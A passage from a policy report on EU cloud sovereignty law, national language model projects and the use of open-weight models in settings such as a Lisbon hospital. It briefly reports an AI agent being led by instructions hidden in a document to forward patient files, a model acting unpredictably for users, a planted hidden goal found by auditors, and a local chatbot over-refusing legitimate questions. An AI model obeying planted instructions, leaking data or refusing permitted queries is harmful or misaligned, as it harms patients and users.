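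Irion also worries that level 1 could become a maximum. The proposal's introduction calls it a minimum, but the article only states that bodies outside the public-order category "shall use" level 1 services. A university that wanted a level 3 cloud for its research might not be able to insist on one. Irion would drop the public-order threshold, or at least define it broadly.

Irion also objects that, from level 2 upwards, the criteria forbid using data generated by the service to train foreign AI systems but do not clearly extend this ban to everything a customer uploads, such as the discharge letters. The guidance for auditors calls for contracts that also cover data the service processes, but it is only indicative. The gap therefore remains, although it would be easy to close.

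The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, called the act discriminatory on the day it came out. Its statement, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), also warns that the act could split the market. The Commission has a good answer on fragmentation within Europe, because several countries already have their own sovereignty rules, and a provider could use a grade earned in one country in all 27 member states.

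The Commission's answer on discrimination is weaker. It insists that sovereignty does not depend on a provider's nationality, but an American-controlled company could not qualify for level 4 however well it protected its customers, and could qualify for level 3 only if the Commission had approved the United States. The real dispute is whether the EU has a good enough reason to treat such companies differently.

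The Commission justifies the rules on grounds of public order. The World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement generally forbids members to discriminate against each other's suppliers in the contracts it covers, but it allows measures necessary to protect public order. This helps explain the threshold that Irion dislikes. If the EU dropped it and let any public body demand level 3, more American companies would lose contracts, and the EU would find the rules harder to defend. Irion's fallback, a broad definition of public order, would carry less legal risk. But the Commission has weakened its case by also making a larger market share for European cloud companies one of the law's objectives, which looks more like industrial policy than protection of public order.

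Some European providers also object to the act. In July their trade group CISPE warned that it would increase dependence on American technology, because most independent European providers could not meet its conditions (Lauwereys, 2026, *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*). This is plausible at the upper levels, since a small company would have to pay for yearly audits and many European clouds run on software from VMware, which belongs to the American company Broadcom. The Commission has made only level 1 easier for small and medium-sized firms, by making their own declarations valid across the EU without an authority's approval, and at that level they would compete directly with Amazon.

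### France, Germany and the fear of tariffs

France wants the law to openly favour European suppliers, as the Buy American Act of 1933 favours American ones. Germany wants a more inclusive approach, Blancato reports. The two countries have argued about this for years. France's national cloud label limits foreign ownership, and France pushed for similar limits in an EU-wide security certificate for cloud services. A 2024 draft dropped them after other governments objected, and the EU has still not adopted the certificate.

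Supporters and opponents of a preference both have serious arguments. Without one, European providers may never win enough large contracts to catch up, and CADA's faster permits for data centres would mostly help the American companies already building them. But a preference might leave public bodies paying more for worse services, and European exporters could face American tariffs in response. Germany has the most to lose from tariffs because it sells more to the United States than any other EU country.

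According to Blancato, the Commission left an explicit "Buy European" rule out of CADA to avoid American retaliation. The US had threatened tariffs in 2025, and that December the US Trade Representative's office warned that it might impose fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued what the office considered discrimination against American ones. It named SAP and Mistral among the possible targets.

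Washington would have a weak case for complaining on principle, because level 2 demands much the same protection against suppliers as Trump's directive of 5 June. That similarity might help the EU before a trade tribunal, but it would not stop a president from raising tariffs on cars. The US could also retaliate before the EU adopts a "Buy European" rule, since American companies would lose contracts under levels 3 and 4 anyway.

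The pressure could continue after the law passes. Irion objects to the Commission running EU-wide oversight because this exposes it to geopolitical pressure, and proposes an independent board of national authorities instead. The United States could ask for recognition as an associated country as part of a tariff settlement. Irion would require the Commission to consult the public before recognizing a country and to publish its assessment of each condition. These requirements would make a political decision easier to challenge in court, though they would not prevent one.

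### In Parliament and Council

CADA is still only a proposal. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) confirms that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decide on an equal footing, so both must accept the same text. Parliament had called for such a law before it saw the proposal, and support for the general aim is evidently very broad. On 22 January 2026 the conservative, social democratic, liberal and green groups backed a resolution calling for an ambitious act, according to heise online's *Digital liberation*. The member who steered that resolution through Parliament, Sarah Knafo, comes from a far-right group, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026) records.

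Agreement on the aim does not settle how strict level 2 should be. In July, Magenta's *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing* (2026) reported that the Social Democrats had chosen the Italian politician Nicola Zingaretti to negotiate for them. In November, members of Parliament argued that the act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, also supports the aim, but the EESC's text on the act, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, asks for the money to be secured "rather than assumed".

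On 18 November the Parliament's research service still listed the act as legislation in progress. The French and German positions in the Council leave room for a stricter or looser law. Even if Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in 2027, the rules would apply only a year after the law entered into force, and public bodies that had to change clouds could take up to another 12 months. A ministry could therefore lawfully keep its current American cloud until about 2029.

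## What national language model projects have achieved

The EU's proposed assurance levels apply to the cloud a model runs on and mostly don't restrict who made the model. Many governments now fund models as well. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Its *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists about 63 that build or adapt models. Several of the resulting models work well in their own languages, but none matches frontier models.

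Some governments pay to train a model from scratch, which means starting from random weights and requires trillions of words of text. Others continue training a foreign open-weight model on local text, which is far cheaper because the base model has already learned a good deal about language and general facts. A government can also back a company with money, chips or contracts and let it choose the method.

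### Apertus and the size of a frontier run

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained the country's model, Apertus, from scratch with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They published the weights, the code and the training data, which excluded text from websites that had opted out. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English, including Romansh. The universities' governing body put 20 million francs into the wider research programme, and the training ran on Alps, a publicly owned supercomputer with Nvidia chips.

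Someone who suspects Apertus of a hidden bias can search both its weights and its training data. Access to both let three teams of auditors find the planted goal in Anthropic's experiment. Apertus's developers reported results close to those of other open models, but not to those of the leading closed ones. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents and got better translations than from Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. Llama Scout is a modest competitor, but the canton needed a translator it could run itself.

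The distance to the frontier is easiest to see in computing power. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the individual weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct its weights. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

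6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Developers of closed models rarely publish these numbers, so the last row of the table is an estimate by Epoch AI. A.X K1 is from South Korea and Falcon 180B is from the United Arab Emirates. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses 33 billion for any one token, so only those count.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
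| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus (Switzerland, 2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Falcon 180B (UAE, 2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| A.X K1 (South Korea, 2025) | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, United States, 2025) | Unpublished | Unpublished | About 5 × 10^26 |

Training Grok 4 took about 80 times as much computation as training Apertus, which came out two months later. The computation used to train frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the largest training runs of late 2026 have probably passed 10^27 operations, more than 150 times the Apertus total.

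An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so training Apertus would take about 4.4 million chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $13 million, which almost any government can afford. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1 billion. These estimates exclude salaries, data and failed experiments.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model, though it will lag behind the frontier.

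### South Korea's elimination contest

In June 2025, South Korea launched a contest to build a domestic model that performs at least 95% as well as the leading ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Fifteen groups of companies applied, and the government chose five. It planned to eliminate one about every six months until two remained.

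*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the total budget at about $350 million. In the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips for three of the teams. It also spent about $45 million on data for all the teams to use, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts. SK Telecom, which made A.X K1, used its own chips.

The first evaluation, in January 2026, turned into an argument about what makes a model Korean. The science ministry had asked for a domestic model whose makers did everything from design to initial training, not a fine-tuned foreign one, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. Naver, the country's largest internet company, had trained its own language model but used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen to turn images into numbers the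 model could process. Naver scored high enough to advance, but the ministry disqualified it for using Qwen's encoder weights unchanged. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that the ministry lets teams use open-source designs but requires them to reset the weights and train them again on their own data.

Another contestant, the start-up Upstage, had faced the more serious accusation that its model copied one from the Chinese company Zhipu. Newsspace (2026) reported that the accuser apologised after Upstage showed its training logs and intermediate versions of the model at a public session. A developer that keeps such records can therefore prove that it trained a model itself.

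The ministry's rule is clear and fairly easy to check, but it measures skill better than independence. Nobody could have taken away the encoder Naver had downloaded, yet the rule allowed contestants to train on Nvidia chips, whose export Washington controls. The better argument for the rule is that a company that can't train an encoder depends on others to keep publishing good ones. By June, Naver had released its own encoder, which NAVER Cloud's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) presents as a tool for defence.

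In the second round, on 18 August, the ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, even though its model, Motif 3, scored higher than its rivals on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Motif, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees, had taken the vacant place. Motif 3 scored 47, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry said Motif 3's score was the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million.

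The scoring explains much of this result, which Kan and colleagues call baffling. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, experts' opinions for 35 and users' opinions for 25. The gap between the best and worst teams was 4 points on benchmarks, 2.4 on experts' scores and 5 on users' scores (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif came first on benchmarks and last on the other two, so its large technical lead earned it fewer points than it lost elsewhere. Some people suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the benchmarks. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*).

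Kan and colleagues' stronger objections are that the users knew whose model they were testing and that criteria such as "ecosystem impact" favour big companies. Motif protested, but the three other teams were still the only ones left in October. Each gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for six months, support that the ministry values at 120 billion won in total (roughly $90 million).

Some of the models are in use. Upstage's Solar generates the AI search summaries on Daum, a Korean web portal, and runs on chips from the Korean company FuriosaAI, according to 정 (2026), in *다음 AI 요약, 퓨리오사AI NPU로 돌린다*. The companies call it the country's first commercial service to run a Korean model on Korean chips, though TSMC manufactures the chips in Taiwan. Several eliminated teams are applying what they built to defence, shipbuilding and robotics, as 남 (2026) describes in *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서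 도약한다*.

### National models with foreign bases

Many other national models would not count as national under the Korean rule. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez (2026) reviewed the 50 language model projects that the CNAS index listed in January 2026. Of the 40 that disclosed their method, 17 trained from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and 4 did both. As of June, 14 of the 25 projects that named their base model used Meta's Llama.

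Singapore has both trained models from scratch and adapted foreign ones. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, with at most 7 billion parameters. It wanted models that handled Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and other regional languages better than American ones did. Later versions build on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. For one version from November 2025, AI Singapore took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens and trained it further on just over 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text.

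That is about 0.3% of the text, and by the formula above it takes about 2 × 10^22 operations, some 300 times fewer than Apertus. Building on Alibaba's model was a sensible choice, and supporters point out that SEA-LION beats leading companies' models on Indonesian languages (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*). But Alibaba had already done more than 99% of the training, so its choices shaped much of what the model learned. Singapore controls the running of the model and its regional languages, but adding a small amount of Indonesian or Thai text is unlikely to change how the model answers questions about, say, Tibet.

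The UAE's K2 Think shows that a model presented as national can be built on a foreign one. A state university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released it as a home-grown reasoning model in September 2025, months after the UAE and the United States had announced a giant joint data centre. They had built it on Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers at ETH Zurich also disputed its published test results, partly because some of the test questions had appeared in the training data. In January 2026 the university released a second version, built on a base model it had trained itself.

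The UAE's older Falcon models come from another state institute, which trained them from scratch. In that respect they are more national than the first K2 Think. But the institute trained Falcon 180B, one of the strongest open-weight models when it came out in 2023, on Amazon's cloud. Amazon could therefore have stopped the work halfway, which made the project less independent than one using a publicly owned machine.

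Lawfare describes TAIDE, a $7.4 million Taiwanese project that retrained Llama, an American model, on Taiwanese government and media text, partly to offer an alternative to Chinese chatbots. An American base suited Taiwan because the project was responding to distrust of China, but it would not resolve European worries about the allegiance of American providers.

Projects that retrain open models also depend on developers continuing to release them. Singapore can keep the models it has already downloaded, but Chavez notes that Meta judged its new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release and that Alibaba has hinted at a more closed approach. If both stop publishing their best models, countries that retrain them will be left with ageing base models. AI Singapore has some protection because it has worked with several model families, but Kazakhstan has less because its AlemLLM is reportedly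 built on a proprietary Chinese model.

### Companies as national champions

France has relied mainly on a company, Mistral, which trains its own models and publishes the weights of many of them. In September 2025 it raised about €1.7 billion at a valuation of nearly €12 billion, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML took an 11% stake, according to *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026). Mistral's other shareholders include France's public investment bank, Nvidia and several American funds.

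Mistral has lasted longer in general use than most state projects, and it is subject to French law, but its small scale is a problem. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, more than 30 times what Mistral had raised in September 2025. Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia chips. Its models also seem to have become less popular as a base for other countries' projects. Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland built on them, but Chavez found no new national project that did so between February and the end of 2025.

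Kaufmann quotes Lennart Kuhn of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, who expects Mistral to compete on control and legal compliance and thinks whether it can overtake the Americans soon is beside the point. Mistral could plausibly compete this way for hospitals and ministries, but only if they buy. Its tiny share of the European chatbot market in 2025 suggests that most people had not chosen a chatbot on those grounds.

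India's government gives Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, subsidised access to chips. According to Singh and Sengupta's *Sovereign AI* (2025), the money comes from the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about $1.14 billion that also pays for shared computing and translation tools. Sarvam's first widely noticed model, in May 2025, was a retrained Mistral model, and critics mocked its low download numbers. By the Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Sarvam had trained its own models from scratch. Woodward and Rogoyski report that India uses Sarvam's models in health and education, and they think India's programme aims to be useful in Indian languages rather than to match the most capable models.

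These companies' interests do not always match their governments'. In 2026 Naver joined a coalition led by Nvidia to develop open models together (NAVER Cloud, 2026). Its founding members include Mistral and Sarvam. According to Kan and colleagues, Nvidia wants this because OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's new computing power, and it would rather not depend on two customers. The coalition gives national champions expertise and chips they could not afford alone, but it also ties them more closely to an American supplier.

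### Who pays and who supplies

Governments invest in infrastructure more often than in models. The CNAS index covers 184 projects in 67 countries and the EU, of which 59% include infrastructure such as data centres, 32% include models and 9% include data. Spending is far more concentrated than the projects, with the ten largest spenders accounting for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine money already spent with announced investment, so they reflect governments' ambitions more than the infrastructure in operation.

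About half of the infrastructure and model projects involve an American company. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. The share that disclose no foreign partner rose from 31% in the spring to 37% in the summer, though some of these may have partners they haven't disclosed. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

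Abu Dhabi's "Sovereign AI Cloud" cost $3.54 billion and is meant to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate. Oracle runs it on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, so it could still be subject to US government orders. CNAS concludes that national data centres only shift exposure "from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another".

Under its InvestAI programme, the EU plans four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each, which European-led groups would run with some public money. If its chips matched the H100's speed, one gigafactory could repeat the training of Apertus in under two days. The roughly 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4 would take it nearly five months, though newer chips would be faster. A European developer could therefore train something like a frontier model of 2025 if it had the whole site to itself for that long.

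American companies will also have expanded by then. Woodward and Rogoyski note that SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000 chips, more than all the planned gigafactories combined, and that European industry pays roughly double the American price for electricity. Europe would also have to import the chips, so an American export ban would slowly damage the gigafactories.

The main shortage may be data rather than buildings. Singh and Sengupta offer a simple model of how much control a country has over its AI models. One term is θ × *D* × *C*, where *D* and *C* are the country's data and computing capacity on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ is how much each helps the other. Because this term multiplies the two, a country with computing at 0.9 and data at 0.1 scores 0.09 θ on it, while one with 0.5 of each scores 0.25 θ. They assumed this relationship rather than measuring it, but it fits how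 language models work, since chips are little use without text to train on. In the first half of 2026, 80% of new projects in the CNAS index were for infrastructure and 5% were for data.

### Whether the money is well spent

Language is the best reason to have a national model. Most Portuguese text online is Brazilian, so a model trained on it may write hospital discharge letters that sound foreign to patients in Lisbon. Portugal is funding its own model, Amália, to address this. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a language costs less than $10 million, so even a small number of users could justify the project. National models may lose this advantage as frontier models improve in other languages, but they should keep it longest in languages with too few speakers to interest a large company.

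Culture is a more doubtful reason for building a national model. Yew and colleagues trace some of South Korea's interest to an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which described the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, while Seoul holds that there is no dispute. GPT-4's answer was accurate, since Japan does claim the islands. A government that pays for a model to deny the dispute is requesting the kind of slant that people worry about in foreign models.

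A country also gains people who know how to train, test and repair models. Their skills matter even to a government that buys all its models abroad, because without them it cannot check sellers' claims. The Korean contest clearly built such skills, and Motif showed that a small team can achieve a lot with them. But Kan and colleagues think Motif may now have to leave Korea to find money and chips, in which case the country could lose those skills.

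A country that can fall back on its own model loses less if Washington cuts it off, which weakens the threat of a cutoff and gives the country more bargaining power. But this works only for tasks the fallback can do. Apertus could partly replace a chatbot that writes letters, but it would hardly help an agency that had lost access to Mythos 5. The UAE has spent more than almost any other country, and it still had to accept American export conditions and limits on working with China in order to get chips.

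The charge of waste is most convincing when countries duplicate one another's work. Chavez found that 43 of the 50 projects he examined had published their weights or promised to. If the Lisbon hospital wants a model that nobody can withdraw, it can download the Swiss one, so Portugal doesn't need to train another from scratch. Adapting a shared base to each language would cost far less than training dozens of separate models of similar quality. That argument will not appeal much to governments that want national prestige or a domestic industry.

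South Korea plans to test it with far more money, putting 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) into a separate frontier model from March 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the rest would buy training data, and participating companies must match the state's investment. A Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网 in *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026) adds that the money depended on parliament passing the budget in December. The original contest will continue and should have its two winners in February.

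The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says the contest is meant to spread AI through industry and the public sector, while the new programme is meant to deal with cyber threats and hard scientific problems. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the two can stay separate, because companies and ministries will use whichever model is better (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

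Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the contest was itself originally supposed to produce a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". If the leaders' training costs keep growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, a programme large enough in 2027 would need roughly $7 billion to $12 billion to keep the same position in 2028.

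## What control open-weight models give, and what they do not

A country that can't afford to train its own models can download one that someone else paid to train. If a Lisbon hospital runs such a model on its own chips, it largely resolves worries that its data will be exposed or its access cut off, but not worries about whose interests the model serves. The hospital's next model will also depend on what companies in China and the United States choose to publish.

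### Two ways to use a Chinese model

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. A doctor in Lisbon could use it through Moonshot's online service, but every discharge letter she entered would go to a company subject to China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. She would only have exchanged exposure to one foreign government for exposure to another. The hospital could instead download the weights and run K3 itself, without sending any letters to Moonshot.

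In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The order covered DeepSeek's own service but did not stop Italians from running the company's weights on their own machines. The Little Tech Association, an American start-up group, proposed the same distinction in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it accepted stricter government procurement rules for models that a company in a hostile country controls or operates remotely. It opposed those rules for weights hosted domestically, provided no foreign company can control the model, access it remotely or see the data.

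Many customers will choose something in between and rent the model from a cloud company that has downloaded it. Which country's law applies to the data then depends on the cloud company. If it is American, the CLOUD Act covers the patients' records as it would with ChatGPT, even though the model is Chinese.

A local copy can also leak data, because the software around the weights can send it out even though the weights themselves can't. If the hospital connects the model to a web search, the search terms leave the hospital. An agent with access to email could forward a patient's file by mistake, or because someone hid an instruction in a document it read. In the US government's 2025 tests, such hidden instructions worked far more often on DeepSeek's models than on American ones. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when its instructions are ambiguous. The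 hospital would therefore have to restrict what the model can access and have its own staff do the security work that a provider normally does.

### Nobody can recall a file

A copy of an open-weight model on the hospital's own disk would have kept working throughout the June 2026 order. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them, so export controls can only work at other chokepoints.

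Most developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, an American company that the US government could order to stop distributing a particular model. That would not affect a hospital that had already saved a copy, but a hospital that had planned to download one in an emergency would be too late. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise organisations to store the weights locally, keep enough chips to run them, and regularly practise switching to them. They also recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, in addition to the open-weight copy.

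However, the hospital's copy becomes outdated. Its training data includes nothing about drugs approved after training ended, and nobody abroad has to fix its faults. Moonshot released K3 under its own licence, which the hospital's lawyers should read. If the hospital broke the terms, Moonshot could sue but could not disable the model.

### A slant survives the download

If a model favors a particular country or company, running it locally doesn't change that, because the slant is in the weights. But a hospital that has the weights can investigate the slant more thoroughly. It can ask the model a million questions without the developer knowing. A saved copy also never changes, so a test from March is still valid in October, whereas a closed provider could have replaced its model by then.

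The hospital can also retrain the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Retraining works for a slant that someone has already noticed, but an auditor searching for others would want the training data. Brookings reserves the term "open-source" for models whose developers also publish information about the training data and the code that produced the weights. Switzerland's Apertus meets this definition, but K3 does not, because Moonshot has not disclosed its training data.

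A report on Chinese models by two committees of the US House of Representatives warns that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). This is also true of any other model with secret training data, including American ones.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) warns Europeans that uncritically adopting Chinese open-weight models just replaces one dependency with another. That is a fair description of the worry about a model's allegiance, and of the position of anyone who uses Moonshot's online service, but it is much less true of someone in Lisbon who runs a copy on their own hardware.

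### Chips, memory and money

Chips run a model quickly only if its weights fit in their memory. The space needed is the number of parameters times the number of bits that store each one, divided by eight to convert bits into bytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, with weights stored at 4 bits each:

2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

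Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would nearly fill ten of them. Servers usually hold eight chips, so the hospital would need two servers. The chip-rental company Vast.ai says in *Kimi K3* that one newer server, with eight of Nvidia's larger B300 chips, has enough memory.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits takes up 140 gigabytes, which would just fit on one H200. But the chip also needs working memory for each conversation. In Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models, this memory is about a third of a megabyte per token, so a patient history of 10,000 tokens takes about 3.3 gigabytes. With two chips, the hospital would have 142 gigabytes left over, enough for about 40 such conversations at once. It could also compress the weights to 4 bits, which shrinks them to 35 gigabytes and usually reduces accuracy slightly.

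K3 needs ten times as much memory as the uncompressed 70-billion-parameter model, but only about one and a half times as much computation per token. Most of its weights belong to 896 "experts", and it uses 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. All the experts must stay in memory, since the next token may use different ones. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to serve many users quickly.

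The table gives the cost of renting the chips continuously for a year at $3 per chip-hour, the price used in the Apertus estimate. It excludes staff costs, and newer chips cost more.

| Model | Memory for weights | Chips | Rent for a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion parameters at 4 bits | 35 GB | 1 | $26,000 |
| 70 billion parameters at 16 bits | 140 GB | 2 | $53,000 |
| Kimi K3, two servers | 1,400 GB | 16 | $420,000 |
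| Kimi K3, Moonshot's recommended minimum | 1,400 GB | 64 | $1.7 million |

For a single hospital, Moonshot's online service is far cheaper than renting 64 chips. At launch it cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A discharge letter that takes 3,000 tokens of notes and 2,000 tokens of reasoning and text would cost about 4 cents, so the hospital would have to write some 43 million letters a year before renting the chips became cheaper. But by using the online service, the hospital gives up the protection of its data and the guarantee against a cut-off.

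Hospitals and ministries could share the chips instead. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national installation running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a lot for a small country, but much less than the billions needed to compete in training models.

### How far behind the closed models

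In March 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 15%, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Moonshot's K3 closed much of that gap four months later. The scores Moonshot published for K3 and several American models place it somewhere between Anthropic's newest public model, Fable 5, and the one before it, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept online in June. Leaving out the image and video tests, K3 beat Fable 5 on 13 of the 33 benchmarks that have scores for both, and Opus 4.8 on 33 of 35.

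Moonshot chose the benchmarks and ran many of the tests itself. Fable 5 was at a disadvantage on some of them because its safeguards sent tasks flagged as risky to a fallback, including 35% of the tasks in one long programming test that K3 won. Those results understate what Fable 5 can do, but they are a reasonable guide to what customers get, since the safeguards apply to customers too.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, agreed in September that open-weight models generally lag behind the best closed ones and that the gap is narrowing. He cited a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability, though a joint British and American test of K3 found that it failed at the hardest tasks. American companies have released stronger closed models since then. In late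 2026 the general gap is still probably months rather than years, and it is smaller for office work than for cyberattack and defence. It therefore matters little for the Lisbon hospital's discharge letters but much more for a national cyber defence agency.

### A Portuguese chatbot and its local rival

The best evidence that a local model can replace a commercial one on an ordinary task comes from Lisbon. Portugal's government website, gov.pt, has had a chatbot since January 2025 that is run by a big technology company and answers questions about more than 2,300 public services. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) at the University of Lisbon built a competitor that runs on their own machines and compared the two in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*.

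They copied about 2,300 pages from the site and split them into paragraphs. When someone asks their chatbot a question, a search program finds the most relevant titles, and the model checks whether the question is about public services. If so, the program adds up to three pages to the prompt and the model answers from them. The commercial chatbot also uses this method, called retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers' main model was Gervásio 70B, which they had made by further training Llama on Portuguese text. They compressed it to 4 bits to fit in about 48 gigabytes.

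The test had 146 questions, of which 125 had an answer on the website. The other 21, such as how to claim back the cost of a tarot reading, did not. Each question also had a wordier version, set within a brief story. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each reply from 0 to 5 on how closely it matched the correct answer. A separate set of 61 questions checked whether the chatbots declined inappropriate requests.

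| System | Direct questions | Wordy questions | Inappropriate requests declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| Commercial gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Qwen 32B alone | 3.31 | 3.10 | 90% |
| Mistral 24B alone | 3.25 | 3.24 | 86% |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |

The best local system and the commercial one performed almost equally well. Retrieval added 0.61 points to the 70-billion-parameter model's score on direct questions, but model size mattered more. With the same retrieval, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.30 points lower, so a hospital with the cheapest hardware would notice the difference. The local system's main fault was excessive caution. It wrongly rejected about 6% of legitimate questions as outside its subject.

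The researchers were testing their own system, and the model that graded the answers was the one they had built Gervásio from, so it may have scored Gervásio's phrasing more highly. The 0.12-point lead is also small, and they reported no margins of error. This is weak evidence that Gervásio is better, but it is much safer to claim that it is roughly as good at this task.

Speed is the bigger practical problem. On ten Nvidia L40 chips, with 100 people using the 70-billion-parameter model at once, 95% of replies arrived within 30 seconds. With 500 people, the time rose to 89 seconds. Those replies were only 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, and a discharge letter is several times longer. The small model took 1.5 seconds with 100 users, but its answers were much worse. More chips or better software would help. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise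 of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, note that the free program vLLM can serve two to four times as much text without making users wait longer.

The experiment covers a narrow job with a fixed set of pages to consult. Many jobs in a public administration are like that, including much of the hospital's paperwork. The results are little evidence of how a model would perform in diagnosis or research, where it can't simply look up the answer.

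### Who will publish the next one

Gervásio exists because Meta published Llama, and a better successor will need somebody to publish a better base.

Chinese companies have been the most generous with open-weight releases. Jin and colleagues trace official support for open source through China's five-year plans to July 2026, when Xi Jinping called for more of it at an AI conference in Shanghai. They argue that American chip controls made openness more attractive to China because it spreads the work of improving models and reduces reliance on foreign technology. Around major American policy events, Chinese developers increased their copying and adapting of language model projects much more than American developers did. The timing fits the argument but doesn't prove that the controls caused the increase.

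Openness also has a commercial purpose. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares it to Huawei's strategy in telecoms. Chinese companies give away the weights, sell the technology around them, and profit from the resulting dependence. The House report likewise calls free distribution a deliberate state strategy and says that China has begun to make money from it. If that is right, free models could become scarcer once the strategy succeeds. A foreign hospital can limit the danger by taking the weights without the cloud contract, an option that buyers of telecoms equipment did not have.

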